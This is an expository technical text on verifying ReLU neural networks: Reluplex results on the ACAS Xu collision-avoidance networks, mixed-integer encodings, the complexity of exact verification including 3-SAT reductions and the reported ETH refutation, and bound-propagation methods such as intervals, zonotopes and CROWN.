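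The implementation used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

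The main test used the aircraft networks, which belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu. The original design looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Kuper and colleagues note that the developers preferred many small networks for hardware reasons, but that this also made verification easier.

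Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to either side. Earlier checks of the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which do not cover the cases between them.

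A property has to be stated in numbers before a solver can check it. In property 3, for example, "directly ahead and moving towards us" means that the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on a heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to one's own, with the two aircraft flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The solver then searches this range for an input for which "clear of conflict" has the best score.

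| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3. Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
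| 4. Other aircraft directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Other aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
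| 9. Other aircraft nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Other aircraft far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. The hours in the table cover only the settled cases and total about ten days. Property 1 alone took 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, far fewer than $2^{300}$. Chains of nested splits also stayed well short of the 300 ReLUs, and the longest for property 8 was 69 deep.

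Reluplex refuted two properties. For property 8, it found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. For property 2, the 35 refutations showed acceptable behaviour. The specification was wrong, and nobody had noticed until the solver produced counterexamples. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if that advice was to turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the other aircraft is far away.

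### Local robustness at several radii

In the same paper, Katz and colleagues tested one of the 45 networks for local robustness at five arbitrary inputs, trying five ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1 at each. At three of the inputs, the network was robust at every radius tested. At the other two, it was robust at 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05. Repeatedly halving such an interval can locate the largest certifiable radius to any desired precision.

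Larger radii were much more expensive to prove. At one input, the times for the five radii were:

| Radius | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in the radius increased the proof time from six seconds to about four hours. In a larger region, fewer ReLUs have inputs that stay on one side of zero, so the solver has more cases to consider. Finding a counterexample can be faster than proving robustness. At another input, Reluplex found a counterexample in 24 seconds at radius 0.05, but took ten minutes to prove robustness at radius 0.025.

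### Global robustness and its cost

In a companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out two drawbacks of local robustness. A proof at one input does not carry over to unchecked inputs. Someone also has to choose a radius for each input, because even a tiny radius may be good enough near the boundary between two labels.

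Their alternative is global robustness, which covers all pairs of nearby inputs in a region $D$ and compares scores, not labels:

$$\forall x, x' \in D:\quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_k(x) - f_k(x')| < \eta \quad \text{for every label } k$$

The label may change at a boundary as long as no score changes by $\eta$ or more between nearby inputs. This avoids the contradiction of requiring all nearby inputs to have the same label. The region $D$ can be the entire input space, so a single proof can replace infinitely many local ones.

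Global robustness is much harder to prove because neither input is known in advance. The constraints must therefore describe two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs. The region is also much larger, so tightening settles fewer of the ReLUs. In 2017, Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Global robustness also has a drawback that faster solvers do not remove. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) notes that its own definition covers any input, including meaningless noise. A network can therefore fail because of images that no camera would ever take.

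For the time being, Katz and colleagues recommended a compromise that keeps one input fixed but still compares scores. They tested it at five inputs of one aircraft network with a radius of 0.018. They proved that no score could change by as much as 0.01 at three of the inputs, 0.02 at the fourth, and 0.03 at the fifth. The proof for the fifth input took 10.6 hours on one machine or 2.5 hours on five machines. The work is easy to divide because different machines can check different inputs and labels.

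### Mixed-integer programs

Another way to encode a ReLU is to represent the choice between active and inactive by a number. In a mixed-integer program all constraints are linear, but some variables may only take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, start from limits $l \le z \le u$ on the value entering a ReLU. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the ReLU is stable, meaning that it is always active or always inactive in the region, and there is no choice to encode. Otherwise they add a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

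$$h \ge z \qquad h \ge 0 \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a) \qquad h \le u\,a \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

If $a = 1$, the third inequality becomes $h \le z$, which together with the first gives $h = z$. If $a = 0$, the fourth becomes $h \le 0$, which together with the second gives $h = 0$. For the first ReLU of the small classifier, with limits of −2 and 2, the last two inequalities are $h_1 \le x_1 + x_2 + 2(1 - a)$ and $h_1 \le 2a$.

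The limits $l$ and $u$ strongly affect speed. A solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, because the problem is then linear and easy. It tries the two values of a switch only if this does not settle the question. In their comparison with Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used a very large constant in place of the limits. This encoding is correct but makes the first step almost useless. If the constant is a million, $a = 0.00001$ already allows $h$ to be as large as 10. The encoding therefore probably contributed a lot to Gurobi's poor result. In an experiment by Tjeng and colleagues, replacing $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric limit increased the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

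They first computed the limits with interval arithmetic, which is quick, then used a slower, more precise method only for the ReLUs that interval arithmetic had not shown to be stable. On small digit classifiers, their program found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

The main result is an exact count of the test images vulnerable to small perturbations, for a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The solver found a misclassified image within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that there was none for the rest. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% that the network misclassified without any alteration. Earlier methods had only bounded this figure between 4.11%, the error rate a strong attack had achieved, and 5.82%, the upper bound from an incomplete verifier. The attack had missed some real counterexamples, and the incomplete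 verifier had failed to certify some robust images. Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

Tjeng and colleagues also verified a classifier of small colour photographs with 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any complete verifier had handled before. The solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the test images. However, the network was trained to be easy to verify, and it misclassifies 73% of unaltered test images. The result shows that size alone does not prevent an exact proof, but it does not show that a solver could verify an accurate network of that size.

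The number of ReLUs that were not provably stable affected verification time more than network size did. The 4,804-ReLU digit classifier averaged about 121 such ReLUs per image. A network of the same shape, trained on adversarial examples instead of for provability, had 546 and took almost 40 times as long to verify. A third digit classifier had 500 ReLUs in total, but about 298 were not provably stable, and the solver often ran out of time, leaving the share of vulnerable images somewhere between 14% and 31%.

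### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but version 2.0, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), uses a procedure called DeepSoI by default instead. DeepSoI adds up how much the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it has to split, it picks the ReLU that affects the total most. Marabou can also hand the problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, because the two approaches tend to be good at different problems. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition, ahead of all other tools that did not use a graphics processor.

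Marabou can also produce a proof that another program can check, which addresses the worry about rounding. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, some combination of its equations contradicts the limits on the variables. In the small classifier, adding the equations for the active ReLUs gives $s = 2x_1$, where the left side must be at least 2.5 and the right side at most 2. Marabou records such a combination for each case it rules out, so a checker can verify the result by redoing the arithmetic, without relying on the search. In version 2.0, proof production works with only some of the tool's features.

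NeuralSAT is closer to general-purpose SMT solvers. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) adapts their standard architecture, in which one component makes choices and another checks whether those choices are arithmetically consistent. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records the ones responsible as a new constraint, so it never tries that combination again. NeuralSAT checks the arithmetic by computing approximate bounds on the network's values. It came fourth in the main track of the 2026 competition, in which Marabou did not take part.

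The aircraft networks are still a standard test, and *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses them to evaluate an addition to Marabou. However, they are now easy for the best tools. The 2026 competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved all 186 problems, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, and NeuralSAT solved 183. Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware, especially graphics processors, and some from a change in method. The leading tools now use most of their computation to find tight bounds on the network's values, and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

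## Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Exact solvers can now verify the aircraft networks easily, but there is no guarantee that they will verify the next network as easily. Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, explains why.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

*AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) points out that a Sudoku takes patience to fill in but only seconds to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) asks whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the full list of friendships can quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

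NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions lie outside P, but nobody has proved it.

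A problem is NP-hard if one can quickly rewrite every question in NP as an instance of it. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete.

Verifying a neural network means deciding whether a counterexample exists, which is an input that, together with the network's output, satisfies a given set of linear conditions. Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex paper that this problem is NP-complete.

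### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three literals (true-or-false variables or their negations). A clause is satisfied if at least one of its literals is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Suppose a host invites Ann, Bob and Cleo. At least one of them should come, but there are not enough chairs for all three. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ stand for "Ann comes", "Bob comes" and "Cleo comes", the formula has two clauses:

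$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \;\land\; (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so a negated variable has the value $1 - x$. For each clause, a small unit computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of the three literals})$$

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the clause unit gives 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the unit gives 1. The host's two clauses become

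$$c_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3) \qquad c_2 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the construction would be finished, because $c_1 + c_2$ would reach 2 exactly when the formula has a solution. But a network also accepts the numbers in between, and these can make every clause unit give 1 even when the formula has no solution. For example, the formula with eight clauses that contain every combination of plain and negated $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ has no solution, since each choice of true and false violates one of the clauses. Yet if all three inputs are 0.5, the literals in every clause add up to 1.5, and all eight clause units give 1.

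The construction therefore needs another unit for each input:

$$z = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

Up to $x = 0.5$ the ReLU returns 0, so $z = x$. Above that, $z = 1 - x$. The unit is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and between them it measures the distance to the nearer of the two. Subtracting these distances gives a single output, $y = c_1 + c_2 - z_1 - z_2 - z_3$, for inputs between 0 and 1:

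| Input $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $z_1 + z_2 + z_3$ | $y$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Only Ann comes: a solution |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nobody comes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | All three come |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | Not a choice of true and false |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Not a choice of true and false |

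No clause unit exceeds 1 and no $z$ is negative, so $y$ reaches 2 only if both clauses hold and every input is exactly 0 or 1. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the corresponding value is $m$. If each clause names three different variables and the formula has no solution, $y$ never exceeds $m - 1$. This is because rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause with three false literals. Before the rounding, those literals added up to exactly the sum of their variables' $z$ values, so the $z$ values cancel whatever that clause unit contributes.

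This gap turns the puzzle into a question about local robustness. Let class B score $y$ and class A always score 1.5. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), class B scores 0.5, so the classifier chooses A. The inputs between 0 and 1 are exactly those within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from this point, so the classifier is locally robust there with radius 0.5 if and only if the host's wishes are impossible to meet. The input (1, 0, 0) meets them, so the classifier is not robust at that radius. With larger weights in the first layer, the same construction would work for any smaller radius.

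A verifier that could quickly settle every local robustness question could thus quickly solve every 3-SAT formula, and therefore every problem in NP. Even a property as modest as local robustness is hard to check in the worst case. The annual verification competition has a benchmark, SAT ReLU, whose networks encode 3-SAT formulas in this way. An ordinary SAT solver can settle the original formulas, which gives an independent check on the verifiers' answers.

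A counterexample to robustness is short and easy to check, whereas proving robustness amounts to proving that a formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists expect that some unsolvable formulas have no short proof that they are unsolvable. If they are right, some robust networks have only impractically long certificates, whatever the verification method.

### Repairing and strengthening the proof

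Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the 2017 proof, although they saw no reason to doubt the result. To force the inputs to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues had used the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$$

where ε is a small constant (not a robustness radius). They claimed that for inputs between 0 and 1 its value lies between 0 and ε only if $x$ is within ε of 0 or 1. In fact its value lies in that range for every $x$ from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1 and $x = 0.5$, for example, both ReLUs return 0, so the input that cheats on the eight-clause formula gets through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with a unit that is zero only at 0 and 1, and the unit $z$ above is theirs with the sign reversed. Katz and colleagues repaired the same flaw differently in a longer version of their paper.

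Another gap concerned the claim that the problem is in NP. A counterexample may not be short enough to serve as evidence for a "yes" answer, because its coordinates are real numbers and can have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Given that list, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can solve those in polynomial time. It also follows that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably short coordinates.

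By this argument, exact verification is hard because of the choice of ReLU states. For any fixed number of ReLUs, it can be done in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

In the extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, their network has $2n + m$ ReLUs, which makes eight for the host's puzzle. The problem also stays NP-hard if all weights and biases come from a set of three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Restricting a network to very coarse weights therefore does not make exact verification easy in general.

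Modeling the computer's rounding doesn't make verification easier either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete for networks using fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic, if the specification refers to the individual bits of the numbers. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, so this version is at least as hard as verification in exact arithmetic.

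### Approximate answers

Engineers may only need to know roughly how large a change to the input must be before the label changes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that even this is hard when the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of the smallest label-changing change to within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 5,000 neurons, that factor is about 8.

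*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that approximating a network's maximum output to within any factor is NP-hard, because it is already hard to tell whether the maximum is zero or positive. Even an estimate guaranteed only to within a factor of a million would distinguish these cases, since it would have to be zero in the first and positive in the second. Fast methods that bound a network's output, such as bound propagation, therefore cannot guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network, unless P = NP.

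### Networks with few inputs

A formula with many variables needs a network with many inputs, but the aircraft networks have only five. It would help if verification were no longer hard for networks with few inputs.

To some extent it does. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary. In the small two-class example with two inputs, the boundaries are two crossing lines, which divide the plane into four regions, and the network is linear in each. In general, $n$ boundaries in $d$ dimensions create at most about $n^d$ regions. Every further hidden layer of $n$ units can divide each of these into about $n^d$ pieces again. An algorithm can list all the regions and solve a linear problem in each, which takes time proportional to roughly

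$$n^{hd}$$

for $h$ hidden layers. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this is polynomial in the size of the network. But an aircraft network, with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, could have on the order of $50^{30}$ regions, or about $10^{51}$. That is far fewer than $2^{300}$ and still hopeless.

The number of inputs, $d$, appears in the exponent of $n$. A running time like $2^d \cdot n^3$ would be much better, because additional inputs would multiply the work without changing the power of $n$. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable and form the class FPT. W[1]-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness here. A W[1]-hard problem has no such algorithm unless FPT = W[1], which most researchers consider false.

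Froese and colleagues proved that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer. Each additional hidden layer raises the hardness to the next class in a sequence that researchers believe to be strictly increasing. Their proof turns a variant of the Facebook question into a network. In this variant, every user has one of $k$ colours, and the group of mutual friends must contain one user of each colour. The network needs only $k$ inputs, one per colour, and each input's value identifies a user. Froese and colleagues number the users so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The sum of two inputs then identifies a pair of users (a sum of 6 can only come from 2 and 4), so a single layer of ReLUs can raise the output for pairs who are friends. The network's maximum is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if the group exists and at least 1 lower if it does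 not.

Depth can also make verification hard. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one input, provided that the number of layers can grow. Even with one input, a deep network can compute a complicated function. For example, doubling the unit $z$ gives $2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function 20 times in a row produces a zigzag with more than a million straight pieces.

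### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

W[1]-hardness rules out running times like $2^d \cdot n^3$, but not intermediate ones such as $n^{\sqrt{d}}$. Froese and colleagues ruled those out under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $m$ variables needs at least $2^{cm}$ steps in the worst case. If ETH is true, the exponent in the running time of verification must grow in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, and listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method.

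The revised version of their paper is dated September 3, 2026. On October 26, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. A day later, Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written an elementary 18-page proof.

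According to Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's algorithm takes a polynomial number of steps multiplied by

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The factor $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, which refutes the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for $2^{100}$ variables. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate when the algorithm improves on exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound uses exhaustive search on all inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

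The refutation therefore makes no verifier faster, but it weakens the case that region listing is optimal, because Froese and colleagues derived their bounds from the refuted hypothesis. Fortnow points out that consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, so region listing may still be close to the best possible, but researchers now need another argument for it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, looks at which of the older bounds follow from the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. He recovers some from earlier work and proves seven more, on graph problems and set systems.

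The NP-hardness and W-hardness results still hold, because their proofs translate one problem into another without assuming the hypothesis. Their implications for running time depend on P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], which the new algorithm leaves open. The algorithm also does not speed up all NP problems. Fortnow notes that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, since rewriting that problem as 3-SAT takes too many variables. The same obstacle probably applies to verification, where a formula would have to reproduce all the network's arithmetic.

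P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A day later, according to Basu and Sabin, he wrote that he now felt a proof was not far off. Even a proof that P = NP might not help verification, because the resulting algorithm could be too slow to use.

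### Worst cases and ordinary networks

If P ≠ NP, no verifier is both fast and exact on every network. The theorem does not establish how common the hard networks are, or whether training ever produces one. The proofs construct their networks from logical formulas, choosing each weight to represent part of a clause. Fortnow similarly points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the formulas people care about. Reluplex settled nearly all of its aircraft queries even though the general problem is NP-complete. The same caution applies to claims that nobody can certify the alignment of an AI system, when those claims rest on a worst case over all possible systems.

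Hard networks are not necessarily rare exceptions that depend on precisely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that small random changes to the weights need not remove the difficulty. But trained networks are not formula networks with noise added, so experiments are needed to determine how hard they are to verify.

The theory suggests that verification is tractable when few ReLUs can switch within the region, because only those ReLUs add cases. This fits the solving times that Tjeng and colleagues measured. If all but ten of a network's 100,000 ReLUs provably cannot switch, at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ linear problems remain. Engineers can train networks to have few ReLUs that switch, or choose an architecture that makes some calculations easier. Froese and colleagues give the example of networks whose output is a convex function of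 the input, meaning that its graph curves only upwards, like a bowl. For these networks, a computer can find in polynomial time the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, if it measures an input change by adding up the sizes of the changes in all coordinates. For general ReLU networks, the same calculation is NP-hard.

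## Bound propagation

Bound propagation requires less computation than exact verification, but it is incomplete. It starts from the limits on the inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If these limits guarantee that the correct label always outscores the others, the network is locally robust. The method is sound because the limits contain every value the network can reach in the region, but they may be too wide to prove that a robust network is robust.

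Bound propagation is fast because it never goes through the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, computed a certified radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. How tight the bounds are depends mostly on how much a method records about the dependencies between values in a layer.

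### Intervals

The cheapest method records only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Suppose the values entering a linear layer have interval centres $m$ and half-widths $d$. The layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, so the new centres and half-widths are

$$m' = Wm + b \qquad\qquad d' = |W|\,d$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. The minus signs disappear because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction pushes the sum further out. A ReLU is even simpler. It never decreases as its input grows, so the interval $[l, u]$ becomes $[\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \mathrm{ReLU}(u)]$. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the total cost at about two ordinary runs of the network.

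For the small classifier with radius 1, these rules put both $h_1$ and $h_2$ between 0 and 2, so the interval bound on class B's score is 4. This exceeds class A's score of 2.5, so the proof fails, even though class B's true maximum is only 2. The bound is too high because it adds the maxima of $h_1$ and $h_2$, but $h_1$ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and $h_2$ only at (1, −1). At radius $r$ the bound is $4r$, so the proof works only for radii below 0.625.

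Intervals can lose precision even without ReLUs. For example, applying the layer that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$ twice doubles both inputs. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the values after ten such layers lie between −32 and 32. Interval arithmetic doubles the half-width at every layer, so it gives a range of −1,024 to 1,024.

Gowal and colleagues recover some of the precision lost at the end of the network by subtracting one label's score from another's within the last linear layer, before computing that layer's bounds. Suppose one label scores $h$ and another scores $h - 1$, with $h$ between 0 and 2. Their separate intervals, 0 to 2 and −1 to 1, overlap, so they do not establish which label scores higher. When the subtraction is merged into the layer, $h$ cancels and the verifier computes a difference of exactly 1.

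### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. Two values that depend on the same input contain the same noise term, so it can cancel when the network adds or subtracts them. Linear layers lose no precision, because a weighted sum of these expressions has the same form.

A ReLU that can switch within the region does cause a loss, since its output is not a linear function of its input. The usual remedy is to enclose its graph in a sloping band and add a new noise term for the position within the band. For a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges from −2 to 2, the band runs from $z/2$ to $z/2 + 1$. In the small classifier with radius 1, the inputs are simply two noise terms, $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, and the hidden units become

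$$h_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3 \qquad\qquad h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e_4$$

In the sum, $e_2$ cancels:

$$h_1 + h_2 = e_1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_4$$

The zonotope gives an upper bound of 3, which is tighter than the interval bound of 4. Its lower bound is −1, which is looser than the interval bound of 0, because the band that approximates the ReLU includes negative values that a ReLU never produces. Zonotopes are usually more precise than intervals, but not for every bound.

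This band comes from DeepZ, a 2018 method. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepZ clearly outperformed AI², an earlier zonotope tool that treated ReLUs less precisely.

### Linear bounds

The two edges of the band have to be parallel, which is why its lower edge dips below zero. Linear bounds drop that requirement and give each ReLU one upper line and one lower line with separate slopes. A ReLU with input range $[l, u]$ needs no approximation if $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, since it is then stable. Otherwise its graph starts at the point $(l, 0)$, stays flat until $z = 0$ and climbs to $(u, u)$. The straight line between those two end points rises by $u$ over a distance of $u - l$, so it is

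$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The graph is convex, so it stays on or below this line between $l$ and $u$. No lower line would be a valid upper bound, because the bound must be at least 0 at the input $l$ and at least $u$ at the input $u$.

The lower bound allows more choices. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound $h \ge \alpha z$, because $\alpha z$ is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 when $z$ is negative.

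The method then works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit for a score, it replaces each value in the last hidden layer by its upper line if the value has a positive weight, and by its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of that layer's ReLUs, and therefore in the values of the layer before. Repeating the replacement eventually leaves only the network's own inputs:

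$$f(x) \le a \cdot x + c \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

The largest value of the right-hand side has a simple formula. For the ℓ∞ distance, with radius $\varepsilon$ around the input $x_0$, it is

$$a \cdot x_0 + c + \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

For the ℓ2 distance, the Euclidean length of $a$ replaces the sum. The method never requires a solver. However, the lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the method must first bound every hidden unit as if it were an output, starting with the earliest layers.

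In the small classifier with radius 1, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both ReLUs. The upper lines are $h_1 \le (z_1 + 2)/2$ and $h_2 \le (z_2 + 2)/2$, which gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1 + z_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

Here $x_2$ cancels because the method substitutes numerical bounds only after it has an expression in the inputs. The resulting bound of 3 is still above 2.5, so the proof fails again.

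| Method | Bound on class B's score at radius $r$ | At radius 1 | Proves robustness for radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $4r$ | 4 | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes or linear bounds | $3r$ | 3 | 0.833 |
| True maximum | $2r$ | 2 | 1.25 |

Zhang and colleagues call this method CROWN. DeepPoly, a slightly later method, comes from research on program analysis. The two are mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which it bounds with tangents and with lines between two points on the graph.

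### Choosing the lower lines

In the small classifier, the upper line is the best possible, and the lower line is not used because both weights are positive. In most networks about half the weights are negative, so the choice of lower slope matters. Fast-Lin, one of CROWN's predecessors, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, while CROWN adapts the lower slope to the input range. With a lower slope of $\alpha = 0$, the area between the two lines is $u(u - l)/2$, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is $-l(u - l)/2$. Choosing 1 therefore gives the smaller area if most of the range is positive, and choosing 0 does if most of it is negative. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adaptive choices increased the certified radius by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin.

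Minimizing the area is only a rule of thumb, since it ignores what the rest of the network does with the ReLU's output. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$ equals $|z|$. With a lower line of slope $\alpha$, the lower bound for $z$ between −1 and 1 is the smallest value of $(2\alpha - 1)z$. Both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ give −1, while $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the exact minimum, 0.

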